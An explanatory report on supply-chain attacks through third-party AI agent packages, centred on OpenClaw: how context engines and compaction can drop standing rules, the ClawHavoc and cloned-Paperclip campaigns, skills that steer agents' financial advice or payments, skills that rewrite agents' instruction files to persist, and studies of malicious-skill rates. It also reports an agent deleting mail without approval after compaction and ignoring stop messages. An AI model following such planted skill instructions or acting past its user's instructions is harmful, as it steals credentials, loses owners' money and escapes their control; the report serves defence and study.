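# Supply-chain risks of third-party packages that change how AI agents reason

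## What an agent package is and which parts of reasoning it can replace

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools, instructions and memory, to carry out tasks such as sorting email or writing code. Most people who build an agent start with an existing one and add packages, which are installable bundles of text, code, settings or model weights that someone else has made. They find these in a marketplace, a public catalogue from which a person or the agent itself can install a package in one step.

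A software supply chain is everything involved in producing a program and delivering it to users, including its authors, the code they reuse, the servers that store it and the catalogue that distributes it. An attacker who inserts something harmful at any point in the chain can reach every user further down. Agents share this problem with ordinary software. In early 2026, attackers placed harmful skills on the marketplace of the agent OpenClaw in a large campaign called ClawHavoc.

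Agent packages pose an added difficulty because some of them change how an agent reasons, while others mainly add an ability, such as fetching weather forecasts. For example, a package that chooses which earlier messages the model sees before each decision can redirect the agent without changing the model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat applications, is a useful example because its developers document each replaceable part in detail.

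### The agent loop

Programmers call the software around the model a harness. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines it as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. The stages in OpenClaw's *Agent loop* reduce to four steps:

1. Gather context. A message arrives, and the harness puts together the text that the model will read: a standing set of instructions (the system prompt), instructions from skills, certain files from the agent's workspace, and the conversation so far.
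2. Let the model decide. The harness sends this text to the model, which answers with either a reply or a request to run a tool.
3. Act. The harness checks the request against the tool's declared format and runs the tool. The result joins the context, and the model gets another turn.
4. Store the result. Once the model has no further requests, the harness delivers the reply and saves the exchange.

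The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It works only from the text that the harness has gathered, so a sentence missing from that text cannot affect that decision. For this reason, freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* ranks how context is gathered as the most consequential engineering decision in any such system.

### Where each kind of package enters

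A skill is a package built around a text file of instructions, often with scripts attached. The agent loads it while the harness gathers context, when the task seems to call for it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah et al., 2026) divides a skill into six parts: the condition that activates it, the instructions, the circumstances in which they apply, the tools they use, the order of execution and the intended effects. To save space, the agent first reads only a short description of each skill and opens the full text when the activation condition holds. From then on, the skill's text is in the same context as the user's.

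Badhe and colleagues propose a rule that when a skill s is activated, every tool it declares must be among the tools that the current task permits (T_s ⊆ T_permitted). The rule would stop a note-taking skill from opening a payment tool. It does much less against a skill whose text leads the model to misuse a tool it already has, such as email.

A plugin adds code to the agent's software, so it can enter at any step. Installing one plugin can also bring in several kinds of package. According to Red Hat's August 2026 guide to securing plugins for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a single plugin may hold shell commands that run at the start of every session, scripts, commands for the user to invoke, settings for tool servers, and skill files. An agent suite, which installs several agents or packages together, brings in still more.

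A tool connection links the agent to an outside program, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to models. It affects the agent at the acting step and again on the next pass, because whatever the tool returns becomes part of the context. Red Hat points out that the owner of a tool server can change what the server returns without altering the package, so reviewing the package would not reveal the change.

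Memory modules store information from past work and retrieve it for later tasks. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin SDK memory and context slots*, the memory module also supplies the instructions for a silent turn in which the agent saves important notes before a summary replaces older conversation. Because those notes outlast the session, a false entry can resurface in an unrelated task. Laboratory work on memory poisoning exploits this persistence.

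A bundled model replaces the agent's deciding step. The package may include the model's weights, but a plugin can achieve much the same result without them. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt and session hooks*, a plugin with access to the conversation can select a different provider and model just before a run begins. The change applies only to that run and doesn't alter the saved settings, so a user who checked only the settings would still see the old model. The operator's restrictions on which models the agent may use still apply.

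The remaining component is the context engine, which chooses the messages, summaries and instructions the model sees at each step. How much power it has depends on a distinction OpenClaw makes when admitting plugins.

### Shared hooks and exclusive slots

A hook is a named point in the loop where OpenClaw runs any code that plugins have registered for it. Any number of plugins can register for the same hook. A slot holds one component at a time, and OpenClaw has two slots, one for the context engine and one for the memory module.

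Because plugins share hooks, OpenClaw needs rules for combining what the plugins return. For example, if several plugins add context through the hook that runs while OpenClaw builds the prompt, OpenClaw joins their text in order of priority. If several restrict the tools available for that turn, OpenClaw keeps only the tools they all allow, so a plugin can remove tools at this point but cannot give itself new ones. Each block of text that a plugin adds to the system prompt is limited to 25% of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

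Hooks are mostly additive, but a few fields let one plugin override another. When two plugins both name a model, or both replace the entire system prompt, OpenClaw uses the higher-priority plugin's value and discards the other's.

Hooks give plugins less control over compaction, the replacement of older conversation with a shorter summary. OpenClaw's *Hook reference* lists hooks that fire before and after compaction, but a plugin can use them only to observe that it is happening, not to rewrite the summary or veto it. To change what goes into the summary, a developer has to either fill the context-engine slot or supply a provider that writes only the summary, a narrower role described in OpenClaw's *Compaction*.

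The operator chooses the context engine by naming it in a settings file. OpenClaw may still load an unselected engine's plugin and run its start-up code, which runs inside OpenClaw's main process. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks*, a third-party plugin needs several permissions before it can read conversations or change prompts, but these are "not a sandbox", meaning that they do not isolate the code from the rest of the machine. Similarly, hook code in Hermes, another agent, has the same access to credentials and tools as the main process, according to Nous Research's *Event Hooks*.

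### What a context engine receives and returns

Every context engine must supply three functions. OpenClaw's *Context engine* specifies them as follows.

| Function | When OpenClaw calls it | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ingest | A new message joins the session | The session's identifier, the message, and a flag for automated check-ins | Confirmation that the engine took the message |
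| assemble | Before each run of the model | The session's identifier, the messages, a limit on length, the available tools and a citation setting | An ordered list of messages for the model, an estimate of their length and, optionally, text to place ahead of the system prompt |
| compact | The context window is full, or the user asks for a summary | The session's identifier and a flag that forces compaction | Whether the operation succeeded and whether it compacted anything |

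An engine may also do work after each turn, such as updating an index or starting compaction in the background.

The return value of assemble matters most because the model receives that list as the whole conversation. The engine may drop messages, reorder them or replace them with a summary, and the interface has no step that compares the list going in with the list coming out. In the sample code, compact returns just two yes-or-no values, and the summary reaches the model only through the next call to assemble.

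Another setting, ownsCompaction, determines whether the engine takes over summarising from OpenClaw. If it is true, OpenClaw turns off its built-in automatic compaction and relies on the engine's. If it is false, the built-in process may still run in the middle of a task, but OpenClaw still calls the engine's compact function when the user requests compaction or the conversation overflows the context window. OpenClaw's *Context engines* shows how a developer with no summarising method can pass that job back to OpenClaw. Leaving compact empty instead disables the normal recovery path, and the documentation labels this unsafe.

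Most users never use a third-party engine. OpenClaw ships with a default engine, called legacy, which passes messages through unchanged and condenses the older ones into a single summary when space runs out. OpenClaw also switches to legacy when a third-party engine is missing, breaks the interface or throws an error. It logs the fault and doesn't use the failed engine again until the main process restarts. (An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Context engine*, from May 2026, described runs failing until someone repaired the plugin.) This fallback doesn't protect against an engine that returns a well-formed list with one sentence missing, because that output passes every check in the interface.

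### An instruction lost in a summary

Suppose a user starts a session by telling an agent that no file may leave the company. OpenClaw passes the message to a third-party engine through `ingest`, and the engine confirms receipt. For the next hour, the whole conversation fits in the context window, so `assemble` returns all of it. When the user asks for a second opinion on a draft contract, the rule is still in the model's context, so the model sends the draft to a colleague in the legal department.

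By noon the context window is full. OpenClaw calls compact, and the engine writes a summary which records that the contract is in its third draft, two clauses are still open and comments are due on Friday, but omits the rule about files. The engine returns two positive values and OpenClaw continues. In the afternoon the user asks the agent to get comments from an outside lawyer who appears in the correspondence. The request is reasonable and nothing in the model's context forbids sending the file, so the model emails the contract to the lawyer.

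Experiments bear this out. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested almost the same case, a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, alongside eight other rules and across seven models. Chen measured the effect as

Δ = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])

where v is the probability that model M breaks the rule when it receives request r, H is the full history containing the rule, and C(H) is the history after compaction. With the full history no model ever broke a rule. After a single compaction the rate across all seven was 30%.

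Chen tested whether a longer conversation could confuse a model even when it still contained the rule. One model, GLM-5.1, always obeyed the rule in a long conversation that still contained it. Given a summary without the rule, the model broke it in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the model never broke it.

Chen's more important result for anyone installing a context engine came from having one model write the summary and a different one act on it. Summaries from GLM-5.1 kept violation rates between 7% and 13%, whichever model was acting. Summaries from two other models, DeepSeek and Claude, produced rates from 33% to 93%. GLM-5.1, which had looked reliable on its own, broke the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from a DeepSeek summary. Its good behaviour had come from its summaries, so a package that replaces the summariser can remove that behaviour without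 changing the acting model.

Prohibitions that models have learned in training, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number, mostly survived in Chen's tests, with violations rising by 6 percentage points on average. Violations of house rules, which models have not learned in training, rose by 50 points. Rules in the system prompt, which many harnesses leave out of compaction, showed no loss. This gives OpenClaw users some protection, because a context engine can add to the system prompt but the interface gives it no way to delete from it. A plugin that replaces the whole system prompt through a hook could still remove those rules.

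In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action until told. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting mail. Messages telling it to stop had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had behaved well for weeks in a test inbox. Nobody has suggested that a malicious package was involved.

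In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment, again with no attacker. Across 100 sessions, their agent never deleted mail without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent failed in 28 of those (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction survived. Even when the researchers restated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions, whereas failures returned to zero in Chen's results.

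An honest developer could easily ship an engine with this fault without noticing. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, for models with very large context windows, scores on standard tasks barely changed when the researchers forced compaction early. In real coding sessions, though, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. Counting finished tasks mainly tests whether the descriptions survive, so a developer who relies on it can miss the loss of the other instructions. OpenClaw's own quality check on summaries has a similar gap. As documented, it covers structure, unanswered requests and exact identifiers such as file names, with no mention of standing prohibitions, and it does not apply to third-party summarisers.

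A dishonest developer could write an engine that filters out restrictions on purpose, and the model would then read the same text and send the same email. The agent's behavior therefore can't show whether the omission was deliberate. OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk, and compaction changes only what the model sees, so an investigator can compare the summary with the original and find the missing line. To explain why it is missing, the investigator also needs the engine's source code and change history. The stored conversation is not fully reliable evidence, because one of the hooks in the OpenClaw catalogue lets a plugin rewrite a message before it is saved to disk.

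A well-designed third-party engine could be safer than the default, so these risks don't justify avoiding such engines altogether. Wang and colleagues found that the summarisers they tested kept only 17% of such instructions on average. A small add-on that stored the instructions separately and attached them to each summary kept over 90%.

### How agent packages differ from ordinary ones

An agent package such as a plugin runs with the permissions of the person who installed it, as ordinary software packages do. Red Hat describes Claude Code plugins as having full access to the user's terminal, local files and environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. The user consents once, to the installation. After that, a skill can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a server, all without further consent.

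In an ordinary package, a paragraph of English is documentation that the computer ignores, but in a skill it becomes part of the model's instructions. Red Hat recommends reading skill files as closely as code that runs with full permissions. It concedes that automated tools offer little help, because they look for dangerous code and a harmful sentence has the same form as a harmless one. For example, whether an instruction to read a settings file is malicious depends on what the skill is for. Instructions written as text can also be lost, as happened with the rule about files. In ordinary software, a program enforces a ban on sending files, and no summary can remove it, but if an agent's only safeguard is a sentence, deleting that sentence removes the safeguard.

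Two established defences for ordinary software partly carry over to agent packages. A version pin records the exact version that somebody reviewed, so that the installer can refuse any other. Provenance is evidence of who made a package, from what source, and whether it has changed since. In the example, a pin would ensure that the company ran the version of the engine it had examined, and provenance would identify the developer to question. The company would still have to test for itself whether the engine's summaries keep prohibitions. A pin also covers only the package itself, so it fixes the address of a tool server but not what the server returns. According to Red Hat, the Claude Code marketplace offered no pinning by content in August 2026, so a user who reinstalled a plugin received the latest code on its main branch.

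## Reported attacks through open marketplaces

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Attackers exploited this almost as soon as OpenClaw became popular. Several security companies have documented the methods used in the resulting campaign, ClawHavoc, in detail.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, disguised as a trading bot for a prediction market, according to *ClawHavoc*, a study by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company. OODA Loop's *Malicious OpenClaw 'skill' targets crypto users on ClawHub* cites a count of at least 14 malicious skills by 29 January, all posing as cryptocurrency tools. On 31 January, seven accounts published a total of 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu. OpenClaw had changed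 its name twice that week, and Antiy CERT argues that users had lost track of which channels were official, which made them easier to deceive.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to help audit every skill then on the marketplace. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), published on 1 February, classed 341 of the 2,857 skills as malicious. Yomtov validated each finding and attributed 335 of the malicious skills to one campaign because their tactics were nearly identical. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, published *From Automation to Infection* (2026) a day later. It had analysed 314 skills from the publisher hightower6eu and judged all of them malicious.

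On 3 February OpenClaw's community announced that it had removed the skills by hand. Two days later Antiy CERT found that 60 malicious packages from another account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Koi continued scanning as the marketplace grew, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Some of the new ones were disguised as security scanners.

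### The false prerequisite

Most ClawHavoc skills contained almost no code. They consisted of documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long and probably written by an AI, that described a useful tool in convincing detail. A "Prerequisites" section listed a required helper program, which was the malware. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open. Mac users got a terminal command that downloaded the malware from the attackers' server.

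VirusTotal examined one of these skills, called "Yahoo Finance". No antivirus engine flagged it, because the file contained only instructions that led to something harmful. VirusTotal concluded that the workflow itself was the malware.

On Macs the program was Atomic macOS Stealer, which its makers rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi, it steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents, the keys that developers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record keystrokes. The skills included 111 that posed as cryptocurrency tools and 29 with names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

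The investigators differ over whom the instructions were meant to deceive. Antiy CERT describes people being tricked into installing the program themselves after reading the documentation. Unit 42 (2026), the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same kind of text as instructions for the agent to download and run the program. Both could be true, since a person and an agent may each read a skill file and act on it. In either case, the malware no longer depended on the agent once it was running.

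Koi separated six skills from the main campaign because they used other methods. Two did search a prediction market, but one line among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another fetched the weather as promised but also sent the attacker the file where OpenClaw users commonly keep their passwords for AI services. The remaining three offered a fake login tool.

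### Why one count is three times the other

By 5 February Antiy CERT had identified 1,184 malicious packages, more than three times Koi's figure from four days earlier. The figures differ mainly because Koi audited the skills on the marketplace at one moment, whereas Antiy CERT counted all malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history, including those the marketplace had already removed.

The attackers had also continued to publish. On 2 February, VirusTotal counted 314 packages from hightower6eu, and the number was still rising. Antiy CERT counted 677 from the same account. Antiy CERT also included accounts behind some of the skills that Koi had treated as separate from the campaign, but these added only a few packages.

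There were fewer attackers than either total suggests. Antiy CERT traced the 1,184 packages it counted to 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067 of the packages. One person may have run more than one account.

### Cloned skills on skills.sh

ClawHavoc's skills were harmful from the day they appeared, but in July 2026 an attacker tried a slower method on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel. The main account is *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* by Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for agents.

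On 2 July the attacker registered a web address similar to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied all of Paperclip's source code, including its skills. By 5 July the skills.sh registry listed the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals and already had installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that instructed agents to download and run a program. The program searched more than 100 places where developers keep passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent the attacker whatever it found. That day the skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list.

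The attacker also relied on agents opening files only when they need them. The main skill files described legitimate tasks, so someone who reviewed only those files would have found nothing wrong. The harmful instruction was in the setup guide, which an agent would open only if it had to install or start Paperclip. Several other skills directed agents to the skill that contained the guide, so a skill could lead to the malware without mentioning it. In the guide, the attacker also described the malicious copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against the genuine one.

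The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, Python's main public package registry. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned harmful, until Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours. Two packages are a small sample, but the difference suggests that in mid-2026 far fewer people were checking new skills than new Python code.

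By the time of the removal, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were and warns against treating the install count as that number. The count combines several related skills, so one user could account for many installs. Some installs date from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Installing a skill also did not by itself run the malware, which started only if the agent followed the guide or someone installed or used the attacker's copy of Paperclip.

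Zenity's marketing was less careful. The press release from Zenity (2026) mentions a malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs, and a headline on the product page *Your Skills Might Be Working For Someone Else* says the skill "Reached 250,000 Machines".

A more recent campaign lured users with "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents, each containing a hidden Windows program that steals credentials. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) relays findings, published by the company AIR Security on 26 November, that an attacker had been publishing these copies since July. GitHub no longer hosts the original account, but AIR still found the malicious files in 487 public repositories, of which 413 were copies made by other accounts. Another 20 belonged to a genuine developer whose access token the attacker had stolen.

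### Skills that steered the agent's decisions

In the attacks reported so far, the agent at most helped deliver a program, and the program did the damage. An attacker could have sent the same program by email. Zenity found that more than 30% of the dangerous skills it identified used agents this way, to download and run files. As with ordinary malware, the response is to remove the program and replace every password it could have read.

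Other skills install no malware but influence what the agent recommends or buys. Unit 42 describes two that were on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the marketplace introduced automatic scanning.

The first, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time a user asked a question, the skill had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server. Every product came with a link that earned the publisher a commission, and the skill's instructions required the agent to always use those links. The publisher could change the agent's advice at any time by changing the list.

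Unit 42 objects that the skill was presented as an adviser but served as a sales channel. Earning commission is not fraud in itself, and many comparison websites rely on it for income. Older schemes of this kind hijack a link the user was already about to click. In this case the agent made the recommendation itself, so the user had no earlier choice to compare it with. Deleting the skill would not undo the harm either, because users who had opened accounts on its advice would still have them.

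The second skill, letssendit, instructed agents to pay their owners' cryptocurrency into a common pool, which was the operator's own wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at its lowest price and then give the agents their share. When the token went on public sale, outsiders could mistake the agents' purchases for real demand and push the price up, and the operator would then sell. Both the agents' owners and the later buyers could lose money. Unit 42 found no malicious program in the skill, which worked by giving agents a fraudulent reason to make ordinary payments.

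*Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) describes an earlier case involving a skill called bob-p2p-beta, which the attacker presented as a marketplace where agents could buy services. The skill instructed agents to store the private keys to their owners' wallets in an unprotected file, buy a worthless token, and send all payments through the attacker's servers. The attacker also posed as an AI agent on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and recommended the skill to the agents there. Public transaction records show that the wallet that created the token also funded the wallet that collected the payments, which is good evidence that both wallets had the same owner.

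There is much less evidence of harm. Somalkar and Regalado, who work for the agent security company Straiker, write that attackers already exploit this route widely, but the tokens in their main example were worth about $2,400 in total, and the one payment server still running listed no services for sale. Unit 42 doesn't report any losses from money-radar or letssendit, or say how many agents used either. These cases show that people have published skills designed to corrupt an agent's judgement, but not that the skills earned them much.

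### Attempts to change an agent's standing instructions

OpenClaw loads several files at the start of every run, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character, and AGENTS.md, which contains rules for its conduct. A skill that writes to these files can keep influencing the agent after the user deletes the skill.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill that did this, devinism, which its author presented as the first AI religion and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer added reminders to both files. VirusTotal points out that an attacker could use the same method to plant a lasting instruction to run commands without asking. Another skill, wake-up, directed agents to contact a server every four hours for new instructions and to recruit other agents. The server counted the recruits. VirusTotal thought wake-up was probably an art project or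 social experiment.

Some skills openly require this kind of control. One is *ClawSwarm*, a ClawHub skill that connects agents to an outside network. ClawHub warns in its security audit that agents using the skill must repeatedly obey remote instructions that can change.

Zenity reports two cases that look more hostile. One skill instructed the agent to rewrite its system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it. Another removed the tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to create new skills and took its place without telling the user. Of the reported incidents, these come closest to a malicious package that replaces part of an agent's reasoning. In its release, Zenity doesn't name either skill or describe what they did next.

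None of the incident reports cited here describes a confirmed attack through a memory module or a context engine. The nearest case is a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, which MITRE (2026) summarises. HiddenLayer used a malicious web page rather than a package to get OpenClaw to run a script that planted lasting instructions in the agent's later system prompts. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions in MEMORY.md, where OpenClaw keeps long-term notes, may survive after the user removes the skill that put them there.

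The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. Investigators exposed ClawHavoc and the Paperclip clones largely by tracing suspicious downloads and connections to outside servers. A context engine that left a prohibition out of a summary would produce no such downloads or connections.

### How much the incident reports can establish

Strong evidence shows that attackers use these marketplaces and how they do it. In the ClawHavoc case, Koi and VirusTotal traced the skills to the same Mac program, and Antiy CERT decrypted samples from the same malware family. Other researchers can check files like these. The evidence for each fraud case comes mainly from one company's analysis.

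The intent behind harmful skills is harder to establish. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that tried to open remote-control connections, but only to machines on the local network, which looked like laboratory testing. The skills also downloaded scripts that led to the theft of login keys. VirusTotal found that many of the skills it flagged as dangerous were carelessly written but showed no sign of malice.

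Incident reports cannot show how common attacks are, because they cover only what somebody looked for and found. The five skills Unit 42 reported had all got past ClawHub's scanners, so they are examples of what the scanners miss, not a representative sample of the marketplace. The reports also don't give the number of victims. AIR's findings include one identifiable victim, the developer whose token was stolen, but the theft doesn't show that a skill was responsible.

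Most of these reports also come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Koi ends its account by offering a scanning tool and a paid product. Antiy CERT recommends Antiy's antivirus software. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* noted that Zenity's proposed fix is also a sales pitch. Koi and Unit 42, two of the main sources, now have a commercial link, since Unit 42 lists Koi's product among those that Palo Alto Networks offers its customers. The malicious files are real, but these commercial interests give the companies a reason to publicise the largest numbers and the most alarming interpretations.

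*ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, found 49 that were likely malicious, far fewer than the 341 that Koi found in a marketplace of about the same size.

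## Counts of harmful packages and why they differ

Koi counted 12% of the skills on ClawHub as malicious at the start of February 2026, while *ClawdPwned* found that about 2% of its sample was malicious. Across other studies, published rates range from about 0.16% to over 36%. Most of this difference comes from what each study counted as harmful, and much of the rest comes from which skills it examined and when.

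### Vulnerable, suspicious and confirmed malicious

A skill that fetches weather forecasts could be labeled vulnerable, suspicious or confirmed malicious. It is vulnerable if its author carelessly left a password in the file, where a stranger could find and use it. It is suspicious if a scanner finds a pattern that attackers often use, such as reading a settings file and then contacting an outside server, although a weather skill may have good reason to do both. It is confirmed malicious only when somebody has checked and found deliberate abuse, for instance by running the skill and watching it send the user's passwords to a stranger.

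*Agent Skills in the Wild*, from January 2026, counted vulnerabilities such as prompt injection (text that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction), data theft and excessive privileges. It found them in 26.1% of the skills it analysed. Its researchers collected 42,447 skills, but Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, put the number analysed at 31,132. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, concede in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* that the earlier method could not separate malice from a developer's mistake or establish that suspicious code ever ran.

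In the later study, the researchers tested what skills do when run. They took 98,380 skills from two catalogues that index public code on GitHub, and used software that searched for 14 patterns to pick out 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate several times in an isolated environment containing fake passwords, with a limit of 60 seconds, and recorded what it read and where it sent data. They saw suspicious behaviour in 762 candidates. Two researchers then examined each of these separately and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it so. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the original sample. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools such as password managers and security-testing kits.

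Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools for developers, scanned 3,984 skills and found a security issue of some kind in 1,467 of them (36.82%). An issue could be as mild as direct access to a bank account or a trading platform, which Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), describes as not inherently malicious. Snyk found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills, and its human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious skills. The headline on these results contradicts them, with figures of 36% for prompt injection and 1,467 for malicious payloads.

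VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) has the largest count of skills labelled malicious among these four studies. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of 35,878 skills submitted to the service as malicious. In 62% of those, the harmful part was plain-language instructions, with no malicious code.

| Study | Sample | Date | What it counted | How it checked | Result |
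|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills analysed, of 42,447 collected from two catalogues | Published January 2026 | At least one vulnerability | Automated analysis | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Collected January 2026 | Deliberate abuse | Test runs, then two human reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh | 5 February 2026 | Any security issue | Scanner | 1,467 (36.82%) |
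| | | | A critical issue | Scanner | 534 (13.4%) |
| | | | A malicious payload | Scanner, then human review | 76 (1.9%) |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 skills submitted to VirusTotal | Published October 2026 | Malicious code or instructions | Automated pipeline | 6,637 (18.5%) |

### What moves the rate

Snyk's three results come from the same skills on the same day, so they differ only in definition. Counting only confirmed payloads, rather than any issue, cuts the rate by a factor of 19, to 1.9%. That is still 12 times the 0.16% reported by Liu and colleagues, and differences in sampling, timing and the strictness of the checks must account for the gap.

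Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh that all five had examined. At least one scanner flagged 31% of the skills, at least two flagged 8.7%, and all five flagged 33 skills, or 0.12%. Changing only how many scanners have to agree can therefore produce almost the full range of published rates from the same skills and scans.

Checking the findings can reduce the count just as sharply. Snyk's detector reported passwords or access keys written into 10.9% of ClawHub skills. Holzbauer and colleagues tested the keys they found in a collection of 238,180 skills against the services concerned, and only about a dozen worked. The figures are not directly comparable because the samples and detectors differ, but many strings that look like live keys are evidently expired, invented or left in as examples.

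The counts also depend on which marketplaces were scanned. Snyk scanned ClawHub days after ClawHavoc filled it with malware, whereas Liu and colleagues did not include ClawHub. VirusTotal's sample is whatever reached its service. Some people submit files because they already distrust them, which would raise the rate, so the 18.5% is a poor guide to what a user would find when browsing a marketplace.

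VirusTotal also defines "malicious" broadly. Its total includes a skill whose hidden command was only a placeholder, and 14 otherwise usable skills with a concealed comment that registers the agent with ClawSwarm. Liu and colleagues would probably not have confirmed the placeholder skill as malicious, since running it would have stolen nothing.

Rates also went out of date within days. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reported malicious behaviour in about 17% of OpenClaw skills in the first week of February. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled between 1 and 16 February, but the malicious share fell from 12% to under 8% because ClawHub grew faster. Removals lower the rate further. When Snyk published, only eight of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious were still on ClawHub. Those eight are 0.2% of Snyk's sample, close to the rate Liu and colleagues found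 elsewhere.

A single publisher can also dominate a count. One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as harmful, all from one template that imitated well-known brands. Without that publisher, the rate of harmful skills would be 0.07%.

Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 a lower bound. They re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that share holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the study missed about 78 attacks and the true rate is nearer 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers, code that waits for some condition, which did not run within the 60 seconds. Nobody knows how many of these would have done harm. If all of them would, the rate would exceed 4%. That is very unlikely, since the initial search also picked up many legitimate tools,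 but any estimate of the rate depends heavily on code that the researchers never saw run. They did not further examine the 94,093 skills that matched none of the 14 patterns.

The security company ESET got a similar result from a much larger sample. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and classed 25,000 as suspicious and just over 3,000, or roughly one in 300, as malicious. A few malicious skills per thousand therefore seems a reasonable estimate for the large catalogues in the first half of 2026, with far higher rates on ClawHub at the height of ClawHavoc.

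However, these rates are shares of packages, not of users, so a malicious skill that nobody installs counts as much as one of the heavily installed Paperclip clones. Of the 62,219 skills.sh skills with scanner results in Holzbauer and colleagues' data, only 755 had more than 1,000 installs.

### Reading a flagged skill beside its repository

Scanners usually examine a skill by itself. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks alarming in isolation, but it may be ordinary in a repository (a project's code and its history) for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many flagged skills still looked suspicious when examined in the context of their repositories.

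The researchers started with skills that two scanners had both flagged. Cisco's free Skill Scanner had to rate a skill as high or critical risk, and the skill had to score more than three out of five on a 25-item questionnaire that the researchers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.3. This produced 8,153 pairs, each with a skill and a repository that contained it. The researchers drew 3,000 pairs at random and could download the repositories for 2,887.

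For each pair, a language model read up to 200 lines from the skill file and the project's introductory file, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It judged whether the project dealt with the same subject as the skill, whether the project's code did what the skill described, and whether the project itself looked malicious. From these judgements the researchers calculated a codebase score. A separate metadata score covered the repository's age, size, activity and popularity. They combined the two as

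context score = 0.7 × codebase score + 0.3 × metadata score

and subtracted a penalty if the repository looked suspicious.

Of the skill-project pairs, 48.3% fell into the top band, where the project strongly supported the skill's stated purpose, and 121 (4.2%) fell into the lowest. In 15 pairs (0.52%), the skill fitted its project, but the project looked suspicious and was not a security tool. Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that scanners working without the project context greatly overstate the danger.

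The 0.52% is a share of the skills that two scanners had already flagged, not the share of all skills that are malicious. If it held for all 8,153 pairs, about 42 would remain, from a collection of more than 220,000 skills outside ClawHub.

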